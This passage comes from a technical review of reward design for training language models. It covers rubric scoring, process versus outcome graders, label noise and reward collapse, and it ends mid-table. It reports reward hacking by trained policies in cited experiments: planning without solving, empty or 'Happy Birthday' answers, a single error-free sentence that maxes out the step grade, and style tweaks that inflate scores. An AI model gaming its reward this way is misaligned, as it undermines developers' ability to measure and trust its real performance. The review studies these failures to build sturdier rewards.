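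Whether the science answers got worse depends on how much a reader values brevity. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's science answers in nearly all decided pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's in 90%. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained model in dialogue and writing. The evidence that training made answers worse is therefore much stronger for medicine than for the other domains.

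### Requiring everything from a grader that makes mistakes

If each criterion is judged separately and all must pass, an answer can lose the credit for a whole group through one wrong rejection. Suppose there are five criteria with equal weights, and a judge credits 95% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones, with independent errors. An answer that meets all five criteria passes them all with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. An answer that misses one still passes all five with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.10, or 8%.

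| Criteria truly met | Average score when added up | Chance of credit when all are required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.09% |

Requiring all five criteria sharply separates complete answers from nearly complete ones, but gives almost no signal among weaker answers. A policy that improves from meeting two criteria to meeting three gains 0.17 in reward when the criteria are summed, and less than 0.01 when all five are required. If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group miss two criteria, the judge rejects all eight 93% of the time, and the group produces no update. In the other 7% of cases, the update comes entirely from grading mistakes. With longer lists, the judge also rejects complete answers more often. A complete answer would pass all ten criteria on a ten-item list 60% of the time, but all 32 on a 32-item list only 19% of the time.

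Even an error-free judge gives a weak signal to a policy that meets few criteria. Suppose the policy meets each criterion *j* with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the expected reward rises as the policy gets better at criterion *i* in group *k*:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

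Here $w_k$ is the group's weight, and the product covers the other criteria in the group. If the policy meets each of five criteria 30% of the time, the product over the other four is 0.3⁴, or 0.008. At 90% it is 0.66, about 80 times as large. Requiring the criteria together removes the reward for isolated easy points, but gives a weak policy little to learn from. In the single-group version of ProRubric, about two thirds of the rollout groups had identical rewards, which may explain its lower coverage.

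The same product applies to exploitable errors, the false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Under a sum, triggering one always adds that criterion's points. Under the conjunctive rule, it raises the reward only if the answer also passes the rest of the group, which happens more often as the policy improves, so the protection weakens.

ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for each group instead of one for each criterion, so its errors need not compound across the criteria in a group. A judge could in principle be right about 95% of whole groups. But each mistake changes the reward more. In the car accident example, the largest group is worth 118 of the 233 points, so a wrong verdict on it changes the reward by 51 points out of 100, compared with about 4 for a wrong verdict on a single 10-point criterion.

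Judges also tend to make the kind of mistake that undermines this rule. Mahmoud and colleagues found that they often credit a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it. In the editing test for ProRubric, changing an answer so that it met part of a criterion raised ProRubric's reward by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 under the sum, so the judge may sometimes credit a group when only most of its requirements are met.

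Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, and by 0.8 points when the original criteria were grouped without rewording. These drops are smaller than one would expect from a conjunctive rule, probably because many of the groups had already failed, so the deletion could not lower their scores further.

A designer can limit these drawbacks by requiring only the indispensable criteria and adding up the rest. For the bicarbonate question, the reward could be zero if the dose is wrong and the usual sum otherwise. With the judge above, a right answer would lose its reward only 5% of the time. Randomly leaving out criteria during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), addresses a different problem. If the weights are equal and every criterion is equally likely to be left out, the average reward is still the ordinary sum, so doing well on one criterion can still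 make up for failing another.

### Multiplying scores

Multiplication is a softer way to require two things together. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a multiplied reward that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. For prompts that raise safety concerns, reward models score each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and for compliance with the safety policy, *s*. The reward is

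$$r = h \cdot s$$

A fully helpful but clearly unsafe answer would get 0.5 if the two scores were averaged, but gets 0 when they are multiplied. A refusal can still earn a good reward, because clear explanations and safe alternatives count toward the helpfulness score.

Multiplying the scores still lets a high *h* compensate for a borderline violation. An answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.5 gets 0.5, more than a perfectly safe answer with *h* = 0.4.

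Errors in the safety grade change the reward most for the most helpful answers, because *h* multiplies any error in *s*. Suppose the safety grader gives full marks to a random 10% of clearly unsafe answers and zero to the rest. A fully helpful unsafe answer then gets an average reward of 0.1, below the safe answer's 0.4. But if the policy learns a style of unsafe answer that always gets full marks for safety, a fully helpful answer in that style gets the full reward of 1.

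OpenAI compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with this method and one trained to refuse unsafe requests. The first was safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, about as safe on other requests, and more helpful. The experiment didn't compare multiplying the scores with adding them, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplication.

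### When the rubric is wrong

A *grader error* is a wrong verdict on a criterion. A *rubric error* is a criterion that rewards the wrong thing, or a needed criterion that is missing. A more accurate judge reduces grader errors but can make rubric errors more harmful.

Let *d* be the share of good answers that meet a criterion minus the share of bad answers that meet it. If the judge's errors are random, good answers get credit for the criterion more often than bad ones by

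$$J \times d$$

where *J* is Youden's J for the judge. Suppose a criterion asks for at least ten possible causes of a symptom, and 40% of good answers and 70% of bad ones meet it. Then *d* is −0.3. A judge with a J of 0.5 favours the bad answers by 0.15 on this criterion, while a perfect judge favours them by 0.3. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) accordingly recommends removing misaligned criteria, and warns that overlapping ones can distort the total.

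Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of error. They had frontier models rate, from 1 to 7 and without the rubric, the answers of the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one. These are the changes in overall quality after training:

| Domain | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

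The stronger judge prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and most of it in science, so grader errors caused much of the decline but not all of it. In the medical run with the stronger judge, three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

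The rubrics were incomplete in that they put 90.2% of the weight on criteria that reward an answer for containing something and only 8.6% on criteria that check for errors or forbidden content. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-checking criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

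This evidence is correlational, with one training run for each combination of judge and domain. The instructions for judging without a rubric also favoured shorter answers, because they told the models to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it makes some preference for the untrained policy unsurprising.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to adding up the criteria rather than to missing criteria, but its results support both explanations. When the researchers added to the weighted sum a criterion that the answer should stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did when they grouped the original criteria. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its score to 43.1, recovering about 60% of the original loss. The new criterion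 closely resembles what the physician criteria test, so part of the gain may be specific to that test.

Rubrics can also include negated criteria, which penalise an answer for containing something. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for each fault an answer avoids, so an empty answer earns some points. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a formula that subtracts this default credit. The choice makes no difference in GRPO, because the formulas differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which cancel when the algorithm calculates advantages. With either formula, an answer can offset a penalty by earning points elsewhere.

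ProRubric's failure clauses prevent this within a group. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. The clauses' effect on the trained policy was less clear, because removing most of them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between training runs.

*C2* (2026) reports that low-quality rubrics made judges less accurate than they were without a rubric. This test measured judging accuracy and did not involve training a policy. Letting the judge ignore rubrics it classified as misleading helped more as the share of poor rubrics rose. When nine in ten rubrics were good, one weaker model did slightly worse with this option, possibly because it rejected useful rubrics.

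## If graders err, do step grades tell more than a grade for the result?

A solution can pass a result grade even when its reasoning is nonsense. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model that they had trained only on final answers. In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. The answer is right, so an answer-matching rule accepts the solution.

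A result grade also doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong, which matters most on hard problems. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, an error-free result grade provides only 0.29 bits per solution, because nearly every solution is graded "wrong". If failed solutions have ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely at any of them, also knowing its position raises the total to 3.4 bits.

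The case for result grades is that each solution has only one grade to get wrong, and a right answer is easier to define than a good step. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive only if it also made progress. Early in the project, labellers often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, because the solution never went wrong but hardly advanced.

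### Ten steps with a 5% error rate

False flags on steps add up just as wrong rejections do when an output must meet every rubric criterion. Suppose a solution has ten correct steps, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If one flag is enough to reject a solution, the grader rejects about 40% of such solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Whether it is still better than a result grade depends on how often flawed solutions reach the right answer. Suppose a flawed solution has one wrong step, which the grader catches 80% of the time. The grader then accepts the solution with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.2, or 13%. An answer-matching rule that makes no matching errors accepts every correct solution, plus the flawed ones that happen to end in the right answer. If the designer wants every step to be right, the two graders compare as follows:

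| False flags per correct step | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Youden's J | Step grader is better if the share of flawed solutions with right answers exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 0.47 | 53% |
| 2% | 82% | 17% | 0.65 | 35% |
| 1% | 90% | 18% | 0.72 | 28% |

In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so step grades must be very accurate to give more information than a grade for the result. They can be less accurate on multiple-choice questions, where guessing often succeeds.

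Averaging the step grades greatly reduces the effect of a false flag. Each one lowers the score by only 0.1, and the correct solution now averages 0.95. But a real mistake also lowers the score by only 0.1, so the flawed solution averages 0.875. The correct solution scores higher than the flawed one in 63% of comparisons, ties in 27% and scores lower in 10%.

Graders that give probabilities avoid some of this trade-off. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, and replacing one of them with a step at 0.2 gives 0.13. A score of 0.60 does no harm if scores are used only to rank solutions of similar length, but a correct solution with 20 steps at 0.95 would score only 0.36. In their tests, using the lowest step probability instead of the product made almost no difference.

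### When are result labels enough?

Two theoretical papers appear to disagree about how much a learner loses without step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) starts from a fixed set of solutions labelled only with their total reward and fits a reward to each step so that the step rewards add up to the known totals.

Errors on individual steps can cancel in the total. If the fitted reward is 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another, the total is right until a new policy takes one step without the other. Jia and colleagues show that this failure is largely impossible when solutions pass through shared intermediate states. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the fitted totals are right for all four combinations. The errors on the two routes in must then be equal, and the error on each route out must be the same size with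 the opposite sign, so the errors cancel however a new policy combines the routes.

The general result bounds the error in judging any policy π:

$$|\hat{V}(\pi) - V(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$V(\pi)$ is the true average reward of policy π, $\hat{V}(\pi)$ is its average under the fitted step rewards, *H* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of labelled solutions. $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and ≲ omits a constant factor. *C* measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did. If *C* stays moderate, the lack of step labels multiplies the data needed by at most a power of *H*.

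The theorem assumes that the total labels are exact, that they are sums of step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Moderate coverage is the hardest condition for language models to meet. If the state is all the text so far, two solutions that begin with different words share no later state, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that *C* then becomes a ratio for whole solutions. Suppose the old policy takes the right option half the time at each of 20 steps, and the new one always takes it. The ratio is 2 if the choices lead back to shared states, but 2²⁰, or about a million, if they don't.

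Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many result labels it takes to tell whether one particular step was good. Each later step can blur the difference. Let $\eta$ be the largest share of the statistical difference between two situations that survives one further step. If $\eta$ is below 1, judging step *t* of *H* requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

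labelled results, where $\Delta^2$ is the size of the difference immediately after the step and $\epsilon$ is the error the test may make.

For example, suppose that each later step has a 5% chance of breaking a sound solution and a 5% chance of repairing a faulty one. Each step then multiplies the gap between their chances of success by 0.9. The gap is 35 percentage points after ten steps, 12 after 20, and half a point after 50. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap ($\eta$ is 0.9² = 0.81), so it is about 8, 68 and 38,000 times the number needed with no later steps.

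In Emadi's example, with a million labelled results and $\Delta^2$ = 0.1, the learner can judge steps up to about 110 from the end if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only about 32 if $\eta$ is 0.7. At 0.7, a 100-step solution would need at least three intermediate checks. Emadi confirmed the decay on artificial chains with $\eta$ set in advance, so these distances are illustrations, not measurements of language models.

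### Do the two theories conflict?

Emadi's explanation is that long reasoning falls outside the theorem by Jia and colleagues, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length. The two results also concern different problems, grading individual steps and finding a good policy. In the example with repairs, a step 50 places from the end changes the chance of success by half a percentage point. Determining whether that step was good takes a vast number of labels, but a policy that gets it wrong loses only that half point. A learner can therefore find a nearly optimal policy without being able to grade its early steps.

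If mistakes are permanent and success is rare, early steps matter a lot. But then very few solutions in the data reach the later stages without a mistake, so *C* is huge and the bound is too loose to be useful. The theorems are consistent in both cases.

They also use different kinds of step grade. For Jia and colleagues, step rewards add up to the total. A requirement that every step be correct isn't a sum of this kind. Emadi notes that a 100-step solution with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average, but is entirely correct only 37% of the time. A designer who wants valid reasoning throughout may care about an early mistake even if a later step repairs it, and result labels are a poor guide to such mistakes.

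*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the positive result to learners that gather their own data. The labels may be noisy as long as they are right on average. But result labels can be uninformative even when a task is short. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the learner gets result labels, but only as about the square of the number of parameters if it gets step labels.

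None of the main theorems deals with step grades that are systematically wrong, and Emadi's main comparison assumes that step grades are correct. As a rough calculation for random errors, suppose the result grader has a J of 0.9, the step grader has a J of 0.5, and solutions go wrong or get repaired at the 5% rate above. A bad step *k* places from the end then lowers the result grader's chance of accepting the solution by 0.9 × 0.9ᵏ, and the step grader's chance of accepting the step by 0.5. The result grade therefore gives more information about the last six steps, and the step grades give more about all earlier ones. Even a poor step grader can add information if the solutions are long enough.

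### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2022, on the GSM8K school mathematics problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one policy on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people. For each test problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a trained grader. *Reasoning error* is the share of solutions with right answers in which people found at least one wrong step:

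| Policy learned from | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Grader trained on results | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on results | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

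The lower end of each range includes only mistakes that both raters marked, and the upper end includes those that either rater marked. The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% means little. It is clearer that policies with similar final-answer error rates could differ considerably in how often their reasoning was wrong.

The two graders performed similarly, but their training data were not comparable. The result-trained grader was trained on 96 solutions for each training problem. The step-trained grader started as a copy of a result-trained grader and was then trained on 1,560 solutions in total.

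The result-trained grader had also partly learned to grade steps. Its predictions matched 85% of the human step labels but 77% of the result labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces a right answer.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with GPT-4 and the harder MATH problems. They used each grader only to pick the best of many solutions, not to train the policy, and counted how often its pick had the right final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained grader picked a right one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The result-trained grader did only slightly better than majority voting, and it fell further behind the step-trained grader as the number of solutions increased. On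 the easiest problems, its picks got slightly worse with more solutions, because there were more chances that it would score a wrong solution highest.

The step-trained grader also did better on recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% against 63.8% for the result-trained grader and 61.3% for majority voting. But the two graders were still trained on different data. The step labels came mostly from wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing, while the result labels came from a random sample about ten times as large.

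To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained grader to label data for small models. They gave the same solutions three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large grader, up to the first step it considered wrong
- result labels from the large grader, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed
- result labels from checking the final answer

The small models trained on step labels made the best selections at every amount of data. The comparison with the large grader's result labels is the most informative, because both kinds of label came from the same judgements, including the grader's errors, and the step labels added only the location of the solution's first mistake. The large grader's result labels were better than answer checking. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

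This is strong evidence that showing a grader where errors occur helps it learn, even when it is tested on final answers. It doesn't show how many labelling errors would erase the advantage, since the labels all came from one fairly accurate grader. According to Lightman and colleagues, the earlier near-tie is to be expected with few step labels and many result labels.

### Mistakes in human step labels

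Lightman and colleagues released their human labels as the PRM800K dataset. Before joining the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept inserting such questions during the work and removed labellers whose work fell too far in quality. The 75% threshold shows that they expected disagreement, though it doesn't measure how often labellers erred. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their own annotations because the annotators often disagreed with others or the problem was ambiguous.

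One mistake by a human labeller can affect the labels of several steps, whereas the ten-step example assumes that label errors are independent. In the dataset by Uesato and colleagues, every step from the first major mistake on counted as wrong. If a labeller puts that mistake at step 3 when it is at step 7, four labels are wrong. In the main phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so wrongly marking step 3 as negative also left the later steps unlabelled.

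Some mistakes are also hard for any grader to detect. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. One solution included a step that gave the number of ways for the bags to end up with the same contents as five, one for each colour. The correct number is ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, either of which he could return. The large grader accepted the step.

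### Labels from completing the solution

Later work mostly changed where step labels come from. Human labels are expensive, so many developers now estimate step labels automatically. To label a step, they have a *completing model* continue the partial solution several times. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

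A wrong step can be labeled correct if the completing model repairs the mistake, and a correct step can be labeled wrong if the model fails later for unrelated reasons. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. The hard label is then "correct" 57% of the time, whether the step was right and the problem is difficult, or the step was wrong and the model sometimes repairs it. With 32 attempts, the figure rises to 97% in both cases, so more sampling doesn't distinguish them.

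Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that hard labels from seven completing models matched the human labels in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models didn't do better. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 66%, and a 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63%.

Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who continues from it. That is right if the aim is valid reasoning, but when the aim is a right answer, the chance of success from a given point is useful if the reward uses it in the right form. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by how much it changes a completing model's chance of success leads to the same best policy as rewarding the result, whichever model does the completing. Rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse policy. For example, a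 solution with chances of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 after its three steps gets a total reward of 2.4, while one with 0.5, 0.5 and 1 gets 2.0 even though it is certain to succeed.

### A noise-aware remedy

Xie and colleagues correct the two kinds of error in separate stages. In the first, a judge model checks whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being graded. If so, that continuation counts as a failure. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%, depending on the models used.

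The second stage is meant mainly for correct steps labelled "wrong". Xie and colleagues train a step grader on the corrected labels. When a label differs from the grader's score by more than a set threshold, they replace it with that score, then retrain and repeat. They argue that little noise remains after the first stage, so a large disagreement probably means that the label is wrong. Their own check makes this doubtful, since about three in ten corrected labels still differed from the human ones. If the grader has learned a systematic error from the labels, the procedure can also introduce that error into correct labels.

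They tested the graders on ProcessBench, where a grader has to find the first mistake in a solution or pass it as correct. The F1 score combines the success rates on flawed and correct solutions. In a second test, the graders picked the best of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Omni-MATH is one of the hardest parts of ProcessBench:

| Labels used to train the grader | Omni-MATH: first mistake found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed | Average F1, all parts | Right answers, best of eight |
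|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, uncorrected | 12.9% | 54.6% | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the first stage | 20.8% | 55.7% | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After both stages | 32.9% | 61.9% | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The improvement is large, and it came from only 128,000 solutions. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a step grader trained on 1.5 million examples whose labels were filtered by other methods, had an average F1 of 73.5. GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training for the task, reached 61.9. On Omni-MATH, the corrected grader still marked errors in 38% of correct solutions, about the same share as in the ten-step example.

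The results on choosing solutions are less encouraging. Without a grader, the policy's single most likely answer was right 72.7% of the time, so using the grader trained on uncorrected labels was worse than using none. The fully corrected grader reached 75.9%, but a majority vote among the same eight solutions, which needs no step labels, reached 75.8%.

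## What happens when step grades become the reward?

Picking the best of several solutions tests a grader on text the policy already writes, but training on its grades changes that text. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a step grader on PRM800K and had it choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem. Its choices were right on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. When they used the sum of the same grader's step grades as the reward, the policy collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5.

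Suppose a policy leaves its answer empty once in 100,000 attempts, and the grader gives empty answers full marks. A set of 1,024 solutions will contain an empty answer about 1% of the time, and choosing it means getting that one problem wrong. Cheng and colleagues' training sampled 512 solutions per update, or about 138,000 in 270 updates, so an empty answer would probably turn up at least once. Training can then make empty answers more common, as it can with any other exploitable error. The grader is unlikely to grade them correctly because its training data consist of real attempts at the problem.

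### Adding up the steps or taking the worst one

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. If a grader gives every acceptable step 0.9, a correct solution with five steps earns 4.5 and one with ten steps earns 9.0. Even a ten-step solution with one bad step graded 0.1 earns 8.2. The policy can therefore raise its reward by adding acceptable steps, even if the problem doesn't need them.

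Negative grades for wrong steps don't solve this. Cheng and colleagues propose crediting each step with the lowest grade in the solution instead. If step *w* has the lowest grade, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps after the worst one get nothing because they can't have caused it. One of their training examples has three steps of planning followed by six of solving. These are the credits under each rule, before subtracting a baseline:

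| Step | Grade | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Rewarding the sum of the step grades makes planning more likely and every attempt at solving less likely. Policies trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. Rewarding only the lowest grade discourages the whole path to the mistake, much as a wrong final answer would. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a softened minimum that gives most of the weight to the lowest grades.

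When the reward is the lowest step grade, extra acceptable steps earn nothing, but a single false flag determines the reward for the whole solution. At the 5% false-flag rate from the earlier ten-step example, a correct one-step solution has a 95% chance of avoiding a false flag, and a correct ten-step solution has a 60% chance. The rule therefore favours short solutions, and an answer that makes no claims has the lowest risk of a false flag.

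Training with the minimum also collapsed, but much later than training with the sum. At about update 270, the reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had started to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used step grades alone. They attribute it to the grader processing text from left to right, which means its score for an opening remark can't take into account that nothing follows.

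Before that point, the minimum worked well. They trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems, and these are the average scores on the five tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Lowest step grade | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Lowest step grade, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

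With step grades, the policy needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and a developer with only step grades wouldn't know which checkpoint was best, because the reward kept rising through the collapse.

Adding final answers for 800 of the problems prevented the late collapse in the main experiment. The size of the gain is less certain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, where it solved 82.5% instead of 60%. Without AMC23, its average is 46.0 with both rewards and about 45.3 with either alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, the combination still leads by at least 2.5 points on the other four tests.

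Grading final answers doesn't always prevent a collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the step grades, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Higher grades without better answers

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using an answer checker as the reward in one run and the product of the step grades in another. The policy trained with the answer checker solved 71.11% of GSM8K problems, and the one trained on step grades solved 31.16%. Because these were separate runs, the figures don't show one policy's accuracy falling during training. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the two results were almost the same (92.33% and 92.00%). Step grades may be less likely to mislead the larger model, but they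 also trained only a small set of added parameters in it, which may have limited how much its behavior could change.

Their step grader was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the most accurate of those that Xie and colleagues compared on fixed solutions. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) also used it, with the lowest step grade as the reward, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with the error-free sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

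Before this training, Tiwari and colleagues had searched for strings of tokens that would raise the same grader's scores on flawed solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score instead fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The grader passed this test but still failed as a reward, so passing is weak evidence that a grader will work well in training.

A second grader, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, had a different weakness. It estimates the chance of success after each step, and Tiwari and colleagues used its last estimate as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the grader was rewarding, they had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025 and then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics:

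| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that part came from wording. The other 57% didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, because rephrasing keeps a solution's structure and any false claims in it. For the vast majority of ordinary solutions, rephrasing had changed the score from a larger version of this grader by less than 0.1. The policy had apparently found a sensitivity to style that this check missed.

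The AIME results are an extreme case, because a model this small can solve so few of the problems that honest work earned very little reward. But policies also collapse in less extreme cases. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into empty or very short responses after about 30 iterations with a conventionally trained step grader. A grader trained by the same procedure, but on labels from an unsupervised grader, did not cause this, so the pattern of labels seems to matter as well as the grader's training method.

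*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should reduce false positives first, since a false negative only makes the policy explore somewhat less, while a false positive rewards an error that the policy can then repeat. Its method cut the false positive rate on PRMBench, a test of step graders, from 69.3% to 47.1%, which still leaves many false positives for a policy to exploit. The argument is weaker when the reward is the lowest step grade, because false negatives then push the policy towards saying nothing.

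### Keeping the grader up to date

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on final answers, tried step graders early on and dropped them. According to the summary of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and a model that grades them "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained repeatedly. The word "inevitably" fits the experiments in which step grades were the only reward, but it fits less well when final answers are part of the reward.

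PRIME, a method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), makes the retraining cheap. Its grader is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for token *t* is

$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a scale factor. Added over all tokens, these rewards give a score for the whole response. PRIME trains $\pi_\phi$ to make that score high for right answers and low for wrong ones, so it needs only outcome labels. It repeats this during training on the policy's newest rollouts. If the policy finds a style that the grader likes but that leads to wrong answers, the next round of labels counts against that style. According to Gupta and Joshi, the work on PRIME found that a step grader left unchanged loses accuracy as training proceeds.

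The method still needs an answer checker for every rollout, and the grader learns the checker's mistakes. The labels also constrain only the total, so two errors of opposite sign on different steps can cancel, as in the fitted rewards that Jia and colleagues analysed. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also identifies a need to make such rewards more faithful at the step level. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9, against 48.0 for one trained only on final answers, though the two had different training recipes.

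Agents act over many turns, which gives a policy more steps to exploit. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a step grader trained on 10,000 rollouts kept giving higher rewards while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Training several graders on different parts of the data didn't expose the problem, because all their scores rose together. Gupta and Joshi state that there are no training studies of graders for agents yet. The 2025 paper is at least a small exception, but the evidence is thin.

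### Consulting the step grader only when every answer fails

A step grader can supplement the answer checker instead of replacing it. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer fails, and for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model this happened on 45.6% of MATH prompts. VeriGate uses step grades only for those groups. For each step, it adds up the grades from that step to the end of the solution, then normalises the totals over all steps in the group. If a group has both right and wrong answers, the reward comes from the checker alone.

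Agrawal and colleagues also tested each part of the design separately:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
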